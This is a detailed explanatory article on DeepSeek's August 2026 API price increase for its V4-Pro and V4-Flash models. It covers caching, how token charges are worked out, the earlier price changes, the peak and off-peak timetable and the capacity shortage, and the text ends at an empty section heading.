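# DeepSeek's August 2026 API price increase for its V4 models

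## What DeepSeek sells and how an API bill is worked out

On 6 August 2026 DeepSeek, a Hangzhou AI company known for very low prices, warned developers of a "significant increase" in the price of using its models, according to *DeepSeek warns of ‘significant’ price hike for its API services* (2026). The new prices took effect at midnight Beijing time on 17 August. Liu (2026) calculated that charges for DeepSeek's largest model rose to between three and twelve times their previous level during the busiest hours of the day, in *DeepSeek不再白菜价* (roughly, "DeepSeek is no longer dirt cheap"), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

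Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in July 2023 and still runs it. Its parent is High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund. The company became widely known in January 2025, when it released a strong reasoning model (one that writes out intermediate steps before it answers) as files that anyone could download. It took outside money later, reportedly raising about $7.4 billion in June 2026 at a valuation above $50 billion. SiliconANGLE (2026) put Liang's own contribution at $3 billion. Rai (2026), in *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times*, reported that the company was raising more money and preparing to list its shares. It raised $15 billion in October, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly raises $15 billion ahead of potential Shanghai IPO* (2026).

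DeepSeek's models are free to use in its app and on its website, and the August increase did not change that. Liu noted that app and web users could try the newest model at no cost on the day DeepSeek announced the new prices. The increase affected developers and businesses that build the models into their own products. They connect through the API (application programming interface), which lets their software send requests to a model and receive its answers. They pay in advance by topping up a balance, and DeepSeek deducts the cost of each request from it.

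### The two V4 models

The increase applied to DeepSeek's V4 family, which the company previewed on 24 April 2026. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training that determine a model's output), and V4-Flash has 284 billion. Both accept up to one million tokens (units of text, often a word or part of one) in a single request, roughly the length of *War and Peace* in English. Both have open weights. The April model card (DeepSeek, 2026) puts the model files and code under the MIT licence, which lets anyone download, run, alter and sell them, so other companies can offer the same models at their own prices.

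Each model uses only a small fraction of its parameters to process each token. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's technical report, describes a "mixture of experts" design. Each of V4-Flash's 43 layers contains 256 small sub-networks, called experts, plus one more that handles every token. For each token, the layer selects six of the 256. V4-Pro has 61 layers with 384 experts each, and also selects six per layer. The parameters used for a token are called active parameters. V4-Flash has 13 billion of them and V4-Pro has 49 billion, or about 5 and 3 per cent of their totals.

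Active parameters affect the price because they determine most of the computation each token requires. Each one is used in about one multiplication and one addition per token, so V4-Flash needs about 26 billion operations per token and V4-Pro about 98 billion, not counting the work of relating the token to the text around it. A chip can do a limited number of operations per hour, so when each token needs more of them, the chip processes fewer tokens per hour and each token costs more.

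A model's total parameters determine how much memory the seller must set aside, because the next token may use any expert. V4-Flash is a 160-gigabyte download and V4-Pro is 865 gigabytes (Willison, *DeepSeek V4*, 2026). *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) ran V4-Flash on two Nvidia B200 chips, while V4-Pro's files alone would fill the memory of between four and five. But many customers share that memory at once, so the cost per customer is small. DeepSeek's old prices are roughly consistent with this. V4-Pro's output cost 3.1 times as much as V4-Flash's, which is closer to the ratio of their active parameters (3.8) than to the ratio of their total parameters (5.6).

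DeepSeek released the official version of V4-Flash on 31 July. It has the same architecture and size as the April preview, so model size does not explain its higher price in August. According to DeepSeek's *Change Log*, the company repeated only the last stage of training.

### Tokens and the three charges

*Models & Pricing* defines a token as the smallest unit of text the model recognises, which can be a word, a number or a punctuation mark. *Token 用量计算*, DeepSeek's guide to counting tokens, gives approximate ratios of 0.3 tokens per English character and 0.6 per Chinese character. The API returns the exact count with each answer.

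DeepSeek quotes prices per million tokens and charges separately for uncached input, cached input and output. Uncached input, listed as a "cache miss", is text the model must process afresh. Cached input, a "cache hit", is text that repeats the start of an earlier request, so DeepSeek can reuse its earlier work. Output is everything the model generates, including the reasoning before the answer. Both V4 models reason by default, and developers can set the effort to low, high or max. More effort generally means more output tokens, and so a larger bill for the same question.

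The bill for any request is then:

bill = cached input × its price + uncached input × its price + output × its price

Take a customer-support program that uses V4-Flash. Every request opens with the same 8,000 tokens of instructions and product manual. The customer's messages add 2,000 tokens, and the model writes 1,000 in reply. At the prices DeepSeek charged before the increase, and with the manual already in the cache, the request cost about six hundredths of a cent:

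| Charge | Tokens | Price per million | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cached input | 8,000 | $0.0028 | $0.0000224 |
| Uncached input | 2,000 | $0.14 | $0.0002800 |
| Output | 1,000 | $0.28 | $0.0002800 |
| Total | 11,000 | | $0.0005824 |

A dollar bought about 1,700 of these requests. If DeepSeek had treated the manual as new text each time, the same request would have cost $0.00168, nearly three times as much.

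### Why repeated input is cheap

At those prices, a cached token cost one fiftieth as much as an uncached one. The gap was so wide because of how the model processes text.

Each token passes through the model's layers in turn. In each layer, the model computes two sets of numbers for the token, called a key and a value. When a later token reaches the same layer, the model compares it with the keys of earlier tokens to work out which are relevant, then blends in their values. This step, called attention, relates a word to its context. A token's key and value depend only on that token and the text before it, so adding text at the end doesn't change the earlier keys and values. A server can therefore store them in a KV (key-value) cache. When a new request begins with the same text, the server loads the stored numbers and starts computing at the first new token.

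The main restriction is that the discount applies only to the opening part of a prompt that exactly matches the stored copy, starting from the first token. If one word near the top changes, the keys and values of everything after it change too, so the stored copy can't be used from that point on. A developer who puts the current time at the start of every prompt therefore loses the discount on almost all of it.

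DeepSeek caches input automatically on disk. DeepSeek's *Context Caching* gives the example of three questions about one financial report, each sent with the full text of the report. DeepSeek charges the uncached price for the first request. It also charges that price for the second, because a request must match a stored unit in full and the second request's opening matches only part of what DeepSeek stored from the first. DeepSeek then detects the part the two requests share and stores it separately, so it charges the cached price for the report in the third request. Unused entries are deleted after a few hours to a few days, and DeepSeek does not guarantee that it will recognize every repeat.

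Caching saves a lot of work. When DeepSeek introduced disk caching in August 2024, it reported that the wait for the first token of an answer to a highly repetitive 128,000-token prompt fell from 13 seconds to half a second (DeepSeek, 2024). LMSYS's *SGLang HiCache* (2025) reports that Ant Group, the Chinese payments company, found an average cut of 84 per cent when it tested an earlier DeepSeek model on a sample of ordinary questions. Both figures measure time, but much of the time saved frees expensive chips to serve other users.

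Cached input still costs the seller money, mainly for storing and moving data. V4 keeps this cost down by compressing the cache, with one entry for every four tokens in some layers and one for every 128 in others. At a context of a million tokens, V4-Pro's cache is a tenth the size of its predecessor V3.2's. The model keeps the entries for the most recent stretch of text uncompressed. Storing such entries for a whole text would take about eight times as much room as the compressed ones, so DeepSeek can choose to store only some of them and recompute the rest. *DualPath* (2026), by researchers at Peking University, Tsinghua University and DeepSeek, reports that in long multi-step work, loading stored caches increasingly limits speed more than computation does. The researchers got up to 1.87 times as much work out of DeepSeek's own system by sending part of that traffic over otherwise idle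 network connections.

### Why output costs more than input

A server has the whole prompt before it starts, so it can process thousands of input tokens in parallel. It has to generate output tokens one at a time, because each depends on the ones before it, so an answer of 1,000 tokens takes about 1,000 passes through the model.

For a single token, the chip takes far longer to fetch the active parameters from memory than to do the arithmetic that follows. When it processes a long prompt, it can fetch a parameter once for all the tokens that need it, but when it generates output, it has to fetch the parameters again for each token. It also reads from the stored context at every output step. In V4-Flash, according to *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention*, 21 of the layers scan an index of the context and select up to 512 entries from it, while another 20 read the cache in its most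 compressed form.

Sellers recover part of this loss by generating answers for many customers in the same pass, so that the answers share each fetch. The official V4-Pro also has a component for speculative decoding, according to NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813* (2026). This small, fast component guesses several tokens ahead and the full model checks the guesses together, so some of the work is again done in parallel instead of one token at a time. Output is still the most expensive of the three charges. On both V4 models it cost twice as much as uncached input before August, and three times as much afterwards.

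### Agents

The support program above sends one request and gets one answer. An agent is a program in which a model works through many steps, calling tools along the way. Coding agents are a familiar example, and DeepSeek (2026) advertised at the April launch that V4 worked with several, including Claude Code and OpenCode. The agent first sends the model instructions, a list of tools and the task. The model might respond with a request to open a file. The agent opens the file, adds its contents to the end of the conversation, and sends the whole conversation back for the next step.

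It has to send everything because the API is "stateless", meaning the server keeps no record of the exchange, as DeepSeek explains in *Multi-round Conversation*. The request at step 50 of a job therefore includes the text of the previous 49 steps. The KV cache does not change this, because it saves computation only if the customer sends the same text again for DeepSeek to match.

Suppose a coding agent starts with 20,000 tokens of instructions and files and takes 50 steps. At each step the model writes 500 tokens and a tool returns 1,500 more. The conversation never grows beyond about 120,000 tokens, yet over the whole job the agent sends 3.45 million tokens of input. If the cache catches every repeat, the job at V4-Flash's old prices comes to just under three cents:

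| Charge | Tokens | Share of tokens | Cost | Share of bill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cached input | 3,356,500 | 96.6% | $0.0094 | 32% |
| Uncached input | 93,500 | 2.7% | $0.0131 | 44% |
| Output | 25,000 | 0.7% | $0.0070 | 24% |
| Total | 3,475,000 | | $0.0295 | |

Without caching, the same job would have cost 49 cents, nearly seventeen times as much. Even one cache miss, if it came at the last step, would raise the cached job's bill by more than half. The hit rate depends partly on how much the seller is willing to store. Novita AI, which hosts open models, told LMSYS that its hit rate rose from 40 to 80 per cent after it added large-scale storage for old caches.

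The cached price, the lowest on the price list, also affects agents' costs far more than those of simple programs. Doubling it alone would add about 4 per cent to the cost of the support request and 32 per cent to the cost of the coding job.

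## DeepSeek's prices before August 2026

DeepSeek had set the prices it raised in August 2026 less than four months earlier, in late April. Within days of launching V4, it had cut the larger model's launch price by three quarters. In 2025, it had raised its prices twice and tried a night-time discount. The August increase looks larger or smaller depending on which of these earlier prices it is compared with.

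### Two increases in 2025

Although DeepSeek had raised its prices by a lot before the August warning, Semafor's *DeepSeek warns of price increase* (2026) presented the warning as a possible change of direction for a company that had set off a global price war.

DeepSeek (2024) released its V3 model on 26 December 2024 at the prices of the older V2 and published the higher prices that would take effect on 8 February. TechNode (2025) dated the increase to 9 February and reported that the price of a million tokens rose from 0.1 to 0.5 yuan for cached input, from 1 to 2 yuan for uncached input, and from 2 to 8 yuan for output. Silicon UK's *DeepSeek Ends Promotional API Pricing Amidst Demand Surge* attributed the increase to a surge in demand and called it the first since the company had become known worldwide. Demand may explain why DeepSeek didn't extend the V2 prices, but it can't explain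 how the new prices were set, because DeepSeek had published them weeks before the surge began.

Demand strained the service that winter. DeepSeek suspended top-ups to API balances, and when it resumed them on 25 February it warned that capacity could be tight during busier hours, according to PYMNTS's *DeepSeek Offers Steep Off-Peak Discounts to Spread Out Demand* (2025). The next day it introduced an off-peak discount. From 00:30 to 08:30 Beijing time, V3 was half price and R1, the reasoning model of January 2025, cost a quarter of its usual price, according to TMTPost's *DeepSeek Slashes API Call Prices by Up to 75% During Off-Peak Hours* (2025). Those hours ran from 11:30 to 19:30 in New York, so developers there could get the discount for most of the working day.

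The discount lasted about six months. DeepSeek's *Important Update* (2025), an email to developers dated 20 August 2025, said the discount would end on 4 September at 16:00 UTC, when new prices for the next model, V3.1, would take effect. Blockchain News' *DeepSeek AI Pricing Changes* (2025), citing a DeepSeek post on X, gave the time as 16:00 UTC on 5 September. The difference is probably a time zone error, because 16:00 UTC on 4 September is midnight at the start of 5 September in Beijing.

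| Standard price per million tokens | Cached input | Uncached input | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| V3, introductory offer (to 8 February 2025) | $0.014 | $0.14 | $0.27 |
| V3, from 9 February 2025 | $0.07 | $0.27 | $1.10 |
| V3.1, from September 2025 | $0.07 | $0.56 | $1.12 |

In September the standard price of output barely changed, while that of uncached input doubled. Developers who ran their V3 jobs at night also lost the discount, so their price for uncached input more than quadrupled, from $0.135 to $0.56, and their price for output rose from $0.55 to $1.12.

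DeepSeek had already raised prices sharply in February 2025, when its output price quadrupled. By Liu's figures, V4-Pro's output price at peak hours rose only slightly more in August 2026, to 4.5 times its old level. Cached input rose far more steeply the second time, twelvefold on V4-Pro at peak hours against fivefold on V3. In February 2025 DeepSeek was ending a 45-day introductory offer on the date it had given customers at the start, whereas in August 2026 it raised prices that it had made standard only in May.

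### V4's launch prices

DeepSeek's prices had fallen considerably by 24 April 2026, when it launched V4. V4-Flash cost $0.14 for uncached input and $0.28 for output, a quarter of what V3.1 had cost the previous September. In yuan, the prices were 1 and 2, the same as in V3's introductory offer. V4-Pro cost much more, at $1.74 for uncached input and $3.48 for output. Fortune (2026) still considered V4's prices unusually low for the industry, where other developers were raising theirs.

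V4-Pro therefore cost twelve times as much as V4-Flash on both charges. The difference in computation can't explain that gap, since V4-Pro uses only 3.8 times as many active parameters. According to Digital Pakistan, DeepSeek attributed the gap to a shortage of high-end computing power.

DeepSeek said at the launch that it could serve only a limited amount of V4-Pro traffic for the time being, according to Yicai Global's *China’s DeepSeek Unveils New AI Model Just Hours After OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 Release*. It expected the price to drop once Huawei's Atlas 950 SuperPoD, a computing cluster built on Huawei's Ascend chips, was in large-scale use in the second half of the year. BestHub's *DeepSeek-V4 Unveiled* describes the expected reduction as substantial, but neither account gives a figure. The forecast covered only V4-Pro, so V4-Flash users had no particular reason to expect lower prices.

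### The cuts of April and May

DeepSeek announced two price cuts together within days of the launch. It took 75 per cent off all V4-Pro charges until 5 May, and it cut the price of cached input on both models to a tenth of its previous level, with no end date. Gülen (2026), in *DeepSeek slashes V4-Pro API pricing with major discount*, dates the announcement to Saturday 25 April, the day after the launch, but The Next Web's *DeepSeek cuts V4-Pro prices by 75% and slashes API cache costs* (2026) dates it to Monday 27 April.

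Both reductions, one to a tenth and the other to a quarter, applied to V4-Pro's cached input. Its price fell from $0.145 at launch to $0.003625, one fortieth of the launch price.

| Price per million tokens | Cached input | Uncached input | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| V4-Pro at launch | $0.145 | $1.74 | $3.48 |
| V4-Pro after the April cuts | $0.003625 | $0.435 | $0.87 |
| V4-Flash at launch | $0.028 | $0.14 | $0.28 |
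| V4-Flash after the April cuts | $0.0028 | $0.14 | $0.28 |

For agents, the cut in the price of cached input was worth more than the 75 per cent discount that news reports led with. In the 50-step coding job from the previous section, about 3.36 million of the 3.48 million tokens are cached input. On V4-Pro, the job cost 74 cents at the launch prices and 7.5 cents after the cuts, a saving of 90 per cent. With only the 75 per cent discount, it would have cost 18 cents. On V4-Flash, the cost of the same job fell from 11.4 cents to just under 3 cents, although DeepSeek cut only the price of cached input.

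By 7 May DeepSeek had extended the discount to 31 May, according to a reading of its price table in *LLM API 公開価格* (roughly, "published LLM API prices"), a price-comparison site. On 22 May it made the discount permanent. DeepSeek wrote in a footnote to the price table, reproduced in the Hacker News thread *DeepSeek makes the V4 Pro price discount permanent*, that V4-Pro's price would be "officially adjusted to 1/4 of the original price" when the promotion ended. Developers were already paying that price, so their bills didn't change on 1 June.

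Reuters' *China's DeepSeek to make permanent 75% price cut* (2026) gives the old V4-Pro prices as 0.1 to 24 yuan and the new ones as 0.025 to 6 yuan. The old price of 0.1 yuan for cached input already includes the April cut to a tenth of the launch price of 1 yuan. The Reuters figures therefore show a 75% fall in the price of cached input, but the total fall since launch was 97.5%.

Reuters and Caixin's *DeepSeek Cuts Flagship AI Model Prices by 75% as Funding Round Looms* (2026) both called the cut permanent, but the new standard price lasted eleven weeks. The footnote sets that price with no end date, but DeepSeek did not promise there to keep it for any length of time, and it reserves the right on its price page to adjust prices.

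It is unclear how the May decision relates to the April forecast. DeepSeek did not disclose whether a larger supply of Ascend 950 chips was behind the decision, according to Reuters. V4-Pro's output now cost about three times as much as V4-Flash's instead of twelve times, so whatever extra DeepSeek had charged for scarce capacity was gone by late April, well before the second half of the year, when it had expected the new clusters. Customers could conclude either that the promised reduction had come early or that a further one was still coming. In August, Liu found users still hoping that Ascend chips would flood the market so that DeepSeek would lower its prices again.

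### The June plan for peak-hour prices

On Monday 29 June, DeepSeek emailed its API customers about a new pricing scheme. Jiang (2026), who saw the email, reported in *DeepSeek bucks China’s AI price war with peak-hour surcharges for API services* that all V4 prices would double from 9:00 to 12:00 and from 14:00 to 18:00 Beijing time, and stay the same at other hours. DeepSeek said it wanted to distribute resources better and make the service more stable.

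| Planned price per million tokens | Cached input | Uncached input | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| V4-Pro, peak hours | $0.00725 | $0.87 | $1.74 |
| V4-Pro, other hours | $0.003625 | $0.435 | $0.87 |
| V4-Flash, peak hours | $0.0056 | $0.28 | $0.56 |
| V4-Flash, other hours | $0.0028 | $0.14 | $0.28 |

The peak periods add up to seven hours a day, and TechNode (2026) reported that they would apply every day, including weekends. A developer with constant traffic around the clock would have paid double for seven hours in every 24, or 29 per cent more overall. One whose customers were all in Chinese offices could have paid nearly twice as much. In New York in summer, the peak hours run from 21:00 to midnight and from 2:00 to 6:00, so the double price would have applied to jobs left to run overnight but not to use during the American working day.

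The 2025 discount had also made busy hours twice as expensive as quiet ones, at least for V3, but it did so by lowering the price of the quiet hours. DeepSeek now proposed to raise the price of the busy hours instead.

DeepSeek tied the new prices to the official release of V4, which it then expected in mid-July, and did not give a calendar date. It promised to email customers 24 hours before the prices took effect.

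### Whether DeepSeek applied the plan

Accounts differ on whether anyone paid the doubled prices. On 7 August, Semafor wrote that DeepSeek had introduced peak-hour surcharges in recent weeks. Park, in *DeepSeek Reverses the Price War*, also treats the surcharge as effective from mid-July. But Park was writing around the start of July, six weeks after the May price cut, so the date probably comes from DeepSeek's plan rather than from customers' bills.

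DeepSeek's *更新日志* (2026), the Chinese version of its change log, dates the official V4-Flash to 31 July and the official V4-Pro to 13 August. DeepSeek had made the surcharge depend on the official release, so it had no reason to start charging it in mid-July.

That leaves the two weeks or so after 31 July, when the official V4-Flash was out and DeepSeek could have begun charging more for that model at least. The prices that people recorded in this period are evidence against it:

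- On 31 July Willison (2026), in *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731*, gave V4-Flash's prices as $0.14 for input and $0.27 for output, with no peak rate.
- On 13 August Rai reported that the new peak price of $1.32 for V4-Flash's output was more than four times the current level. It is 4.7 times $0.28, but only 2.4 times the $0.56 that developers would have been paying at peak hours under the June plan.

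On the evening of 13 August, Liu gave V4-Pro's current prices as 0.025, 3 and 6 yuan, the same at all hours. TechNode found the official version, V4-Pro-0813, listed in DeepSeek's documentation at the matching dollar prices of $0.003625, $0.435 and $0.87.

DeepSeek's own announcements also suggest that peak pricing did not start in July. On 13 August DeepSeek (2026) told developers that it was "introducing peak and off-peak rates", with effect from 16:00 UTC on 16 August. In the Chinese change log, it used the future tense, writing that it would adopt peak and off-peak pricing now that the whole V4 family was officially out. DeepSeek is unlikely to have described the scheme this way if customers had already been paying peak prices for a month. The log has no July entry about prices, but that alone would prove little, because it also omits the April and May cuts.

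DeepSeek almost certainly never charged the June prices. In August it kept the plan's hours and two-to-one ratio but set higher prices, and it later limited the peak rates to weekdays in its price list.

Developers therefore paid the flat prices of late April until 16 August, and Liu's multiples of three to twelve for V4-Pro are measured from those prices. Compared with the April launch prices, the same peak rates are 70 per cent lower for cached input, 24 per cent lower for uncached input and 14 per cent higher for output. This comparison has little bearing on what developers paid, because V4-Pro sold at its launch price for three days at most. But it suggests that DeepSeek was returning to roughly what it had first thought the model should cost while computing power was scarce. V4-Flash's uncached input and output, by contrast, had never cost more than $0.14 and $0.28, and at peak hours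 these charges rose to 3.1 and 4.7 times their launch level. A developer who had budgeted $1.74 for a million tokens of V4-Pro output at peak hours, based on the June email, faced a price 2.3 times as high.

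## The August announcements and the new price list

DeepSeek announced the increase in two stages, a week apart. On Thursday 6 August, it said on its developer documentation page that it would raise overall API prices "in the near future", with a "significant increase expected", according to *DeepSeek warns of ‘significant’ price hike for its API services*. It advised customers to plan their usage around the increase and promised details in a separate notice. TechNode's *DeepSeek Plans Significant API Price Increases* (2026) reported that the warning gave no new rates or start date. Without these, developers couldn't yet budget for the increase.

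The price list followed on Thursday 13 August, when DeepSeek announced it and the official release of V4-Pro in a pop-up on its website. China Securities Journal's *DeepSeek API服务，8月17日起调价* (2026) (roughly, "DeepSeek's API prices change from 17 August") had the full list by 19:49 Beijing time. The model had gone live unannounced the evening before, when DeepSeek's page still showed the old price of 3 yuan for uncached input, according to *DeepSeek周末半价优惠* (2026) (roughly, "DeepSeek's half-price weekends") on the Chinese financial news site JRJ.

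The new prices took effect at 00:00 on Monday 17 August, a little over three days later. That was more than the 24 hours' notice DeepSeek had promised in June, but it gave companies in China only one full working day, Friday, to prepare. They couldn't lock in the old prices by topping up early, because DeepSeek holds balances as money rather than tokens.

DeepSeek's English announcement set the price increase to start at 16:00 UTC on Sunday 16 August, which was noon in New York, 17:00 in London and the start of Monday 17 August in Beijing. Rai and Engadget's *DeepSeek's AI models are about to cost four times more* therefore gave the date as 16 August, while Chinese outlets gave it as 17 August. The first peak period began nine hours after the change, at 9:00 Beijing time.

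DeepSeek's stated reason was "to allocate resources more reasonably", Rai reported, almost the same reason it had given in its June email. This explains why DeepSeek would charge more at peak times, since the difference gives customers a reason to move work that can wait, but not why off-peak prices rose too. The June plan had the same two-to-one ratio between peak and off-peak prices but left off-peak prices unchanged.

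### Old and new prices

The table gives prices per million tokens. The new dollar prices come from DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing*, and the multiples compare the yuan prices.

| | Before 17 August | Off-peak | Peak | Off-peak multiple | Peak multiple |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| V4-Flash, cached input | $0.0028 (¥0.02) | $0.007 (¥0.05) | $0.014 (¥0.10) | 2.5 | 5 |
| V4-Flash, uncached input | $0.14 (¥1) | $0.22 (¥1.5) | $0.44 (¥3) | 1.5 | 3 |
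| V4-Flash, output | $0.28 (¥2) | $0.66 (¥4.5) | $1.32 (¥9) | 2.25 | 4.5 |
| V4-Pro, cached input | $0.003625 (¥0.025) | $0.022 (¥0.15) | $0.044 (¥0.30) | 6 | 12 |
| V4-Pro, uncached input | $0.435 (¥3) | $0.66 (¥4.5) | $1.32 (¥9) | 1.5 | 3 |
| V4-Pro, output | $0.87 (¥6) | $1.98 (¥13.5) | $3.96 (¥27) | 2.25 | 4.5 |

Most prices rose by a slightly larger factor in dollars than in yuan, because DeepSeek used a different exchange rate for the new list. The old V4-Flash prices imply about 7.1 yuan to the dollar, and most of the new prices imply about 6.8. The peak-hour price of V4-Flash output therefore rose to 4.5 times its old level in yuan and 4.7 times in dollars.

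DeepSeek's announcement described off-peak rates as "50% lower than peak", but every off-peak price in the table is higher than the old price. A developer who moved all work to nights and weekends still paid 50% more for uncached input and more than twice as much for output. Zhang, in *DeepSeek宣布API涨价，8月17日起峰值价格最高涨至27元* (roughly, "DeepSeek announces API price rise, with peak prices of up to 27 yuan from 17 August"), made this point about V4-Pro's output, but also noted that the lower rate gave some relief to customers whose batch jobs can wait.

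On four of the six charges, the August off-peak prices were higher than the peak prices in the June plan, which DeepSeek had told customers to expect seven weeks earlier. V4-Pro output, for example, would have cost 12 yuan at peak hours under the June plan, but in August it cost 13.5 yuan even off-peak. Only uncached input was cheaper off-peak than the June plan's peak price, at 4.5 yuan instead of 6 on V4-Pro and 1.5 instead of 2 on V4-Flash.

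These multiples assume that customers had been paying the same price at all hours. But on 6 August the Hong Kong China News Agency reported in *DeepSeek計劃大幅上調API服務定價* (2026) (roughly, "DeepSeek plans a large increase in API prices") that DeepSeek was already charging double at peak hours on working days. If so, all the peak multiples should be half as large, and V4-Pro's peak output price rose from 12 yuan to 27 instead of from 6. The report is probably mistaken, given the evidence that DeepSeek never charged the June prices. It also limits peak pricing to working days, while the June plan and the first August timetable both included weekends.

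### Where "four times" and "1,100%" came from

News reports gave different figures for the increase because they used different lines of the price list. Engadget's "four times more" refers to V4-Pro's output price at peak hours, which went from $0.87 to $3.96, or 4.6 times the old price. Rai's "more than four times" also refers to output, with V4-Flash's rise from $0.28 to $1.32 as the first example. Zhang's increase of 350 per cent refers to V4-Pro's peak output price in yuan, which went from 6 to 27. The new price is 4.5 times the old one, so it rose by 3.5 times its original level.

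The largest increase, 1,100%, applies to only one of the twelve new prices, V4-Pro's cached input at peak hours, which rose from 0.025 yuan to 0.30 yuan. The figure appeared in Caixin's *DeepSeek Launches V4-Pro and Raises API Prices by as Much as 1,100%* (2026) and Eastmoney's *DeepSeek API今起正式调价 最高涨幅达1100%* (2026) (roughly, "DeepSeek's API prices change today, with increases of up to 1,100%"). JRJ reported it alongside V4-Pro's other peak increases, 200% for uncached input and 350% for output.

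The increases for cached input were the largest on the list in percentage terms, at 400 per cent on V4-Flash and 1,100 per cent on V4-Pro. Zhang described them as relatively small, which was true only in yuan. At peak hours, a million cached tokens on V4-Pro cost 0.275 yuan more than before, while a million output tokens cost 21 yuan more. For an agent that sends more than a hundred cached tokens for each one it generates, the increase for cached input can still add more to the bill than the increase for output.

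### How the prices relate to one another

The new list is much more regular than the old one. All twelve yuan prices follow from a single number, V4-Flash's off-peak price of 1.5 yuan for uncached input:

price = 1.5 yuan × model × charge × time

The model factor is 1 for V4-Flash and 3 for V4-Pro. The charge factor is 1/30 for cached input, 1 for uncached input and 3 for output. The time factor is 1 off-peak and 2 at peak hours. For example, V4-Pro output at peak hours costs 1.5 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 27 yuan. The dollar prices follow the same pattern, apart from small rounding differences.

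The old prices did not fit a formula like this, because the price ratio between the two models varied by type of charge. The next table shows how the ratios changed, again using yuan prices.

| Ratio | At launch in April | Before 17 August | From 17 August |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| V4-Pro to V4-Flash, cached input | 5 | 1.25 | 3 |
| V4-Pro to V4-Flash, uncached input | 12 | 3 | 3 |
| V4-Pro to V4-Flash, output | 12 | 3 | 3 |
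| Output to uncached input, both models | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Uncached to cached input, V4-Flash | 5 | 50 | 30 |
| Uncached to cached input, V4-Pro | 12 | 120 | 30 |

Before August, V4-Pro cost three times as much as V4-Flash for uncached input and output, but only a quarter more for cached input. At launch it had cost twelve times as much for uncached input and output and five times as much for cached input, and V4-Pro's prices were then cut by 75 per cent. An agent that reread a long context at every step could therefore use V4-Pro for little more than V4-Flash on the cached-input part of its bill. The August list made V4-Pro three times as expensive on all three charges.

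The changed ratios also explain why some prices rose more than others. At peak hours, the price of uncached input tripled on both models. The output price rose to 4.5 times its previous level because DeepSeek now set it at three times the uncached input price instead of twice. On V4-Pro, cached input went from 1/120 of the uncached price to 1/30, which combined with the tripling made it twelve times as expensive. On V4-Flash, it went from 1/50 to 1/30, for a fivefold increase overall.

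The increase gave developers more financial reason to keep their prompts cacheable, even though the percentage discount for cache hits shrank. Before the increase, a million V4-Pro tokens cost 2.975 yuan more if they missed the cache than if they hit it. From 17 August, the difference was 8.70 yuan at peak hours and 4.35 yuan off-peak.

### Compared with the launch prices

Even at peak hours, V4-Pro's uncached input cost less than in the April launch list that Willison recorded ($1.32 against $1.74), and output cost only slightly more ($3.96 against $3.48). Off-peak, all three charges were well below the launch prices, with output at $1.98.

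Whether a V4-Pro request cost more at peak hours than it would have done at launch depends on the length of the answer. Let c, u and o be the numbers of cached input, uncached input and output tokens, in millions. The cost in yuan is:

at launch: 1c + 12u + 24o

at peak hours from 17 August: 0.3c + 9u + 27o

A request costs more at the August prices than at launch only when the number of output tokens is greater than the number of uncached input tokens plus 0.23 times the number of cached input tokens. With 10,000 cached and 10,000 uncached input tokens, for example, the output has to exceed about 12,300 tokens. That can happen when a short question leads to long reasoning, but it is unlikely in agent work, where the input is usually many times longer than the output.

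On V4-Flash, only cached input cost less at peak hours than at launch, at half the price.

### The peak timetable

At first DeepSeek charged peak prices for seven hours every day, or 29 per cent of the week. The peak hours are 9:00 to 12:00 and 14:00 to 18:00 Beijing time, which cover the Chinese office day except for a two-hour lunch break. In summer, the second period runs from 8:00 to 12:00 in Berlin and from 11:30 to 15:30 in Mumbai, so developers there also paid peak prices for part of their working day.

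DeepSeek changed the timetable within a week. On Saturday 22 August it announced that weekends would be off-peak all day, starting at midnight. Wallstreetcn's *DeepSeek再次调价* (2026) (roughly, "DeepSeek changes its prices again") reported the notice at 21:22, less than three hours before the change. The new prices had started on a Monday, so that Saturday was the only weekend day with peak rates. DeepSeek did not refund the difference, and JRJ reported that the old rule still applied to usage before the change.

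DeepSeek said the change would let customers plan weekend work more freely and help the company balance its computing capacity, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. The second reason makes sense if DeepSeek had spare capacity at weekends, because a lower weekend price would then attract work from busier weekdays.

The change reduced the peak period to 35 hours a week, or 21 per cent of the week. The Standard wrote that developers could cut their weekend bills by half, but that is true only for work they would have run during the seven daily peak hours. The bill for a program with constant traffic fell by 23 per cent on a weekend day and by 6 per cent over the week.

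The average price for such a program also gives a better idea of the overall increase than the peak prices do. With the new weekend rule, that average was 21 per cent above the off-peak rate. This is 1.8 times the old price for uncached input and 2.7 times the old price for output on either model. For cached input, it is 3 times the old price on V4-Flash and 7.25 times on V4-Pro.

The Chinese government turns some Saturdays and Sundays into working days to make up for longer public holidays, and the weekend rule left unclear whether these days counted as off-peak. On Sunday 20 September, which was one of them, DeepSeek clarified that they would, according to *DeepSeek摊牌了，中秋国庆十天全半价* (2026) (roughly, "DeepSeek lays its cards on the table: half price for all ten days of the autumn holidays"), an article on the Chinese news site ifeng. Chinese public holidays would also be off-peak all day. The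 headline's ten days are the three-day Mid-Autumn Festival holiday, from 25 September, and the seven-day National Day holiday, from 1 October. Four of the ten fell on a weekend and were already off-peak, so the holiday rule removed peak prices from the other six.

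## Demand for V4 and the shortage of computing capacity

DeepSeek said the new prices were meant to allocate resources more reasonably, which implies that it did not have enough computing power to meet demand. It had already blamed several interruptions in 2026 on a supply of computing power that did not match demand and on systems that were not resilient enough, according to *China’s DeepSeek Warns of ‘Significant’ Price Increase After Undercutting US AI Rivals* (Xu, 2026). The most recent interruption, on 22 July, lasted about four hours.

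DeepSeek's explanation of the outage is the most direct evidence of a shortage, since the company runs the machines. But DeepSeek gave two causes, and a software failure can take a service down for four hours even when it has plenty of chips. The outage also came nine days before the official V4-Flash release, so the surge in use after that release can't have caused it. The surge also can't explain why DeepSeek wanted peak pricing, which it had already planned in June. It may explain why the August prices were so much higher than the planned ones, because the official V4-Flash came out in between.

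### Usage in July and early August

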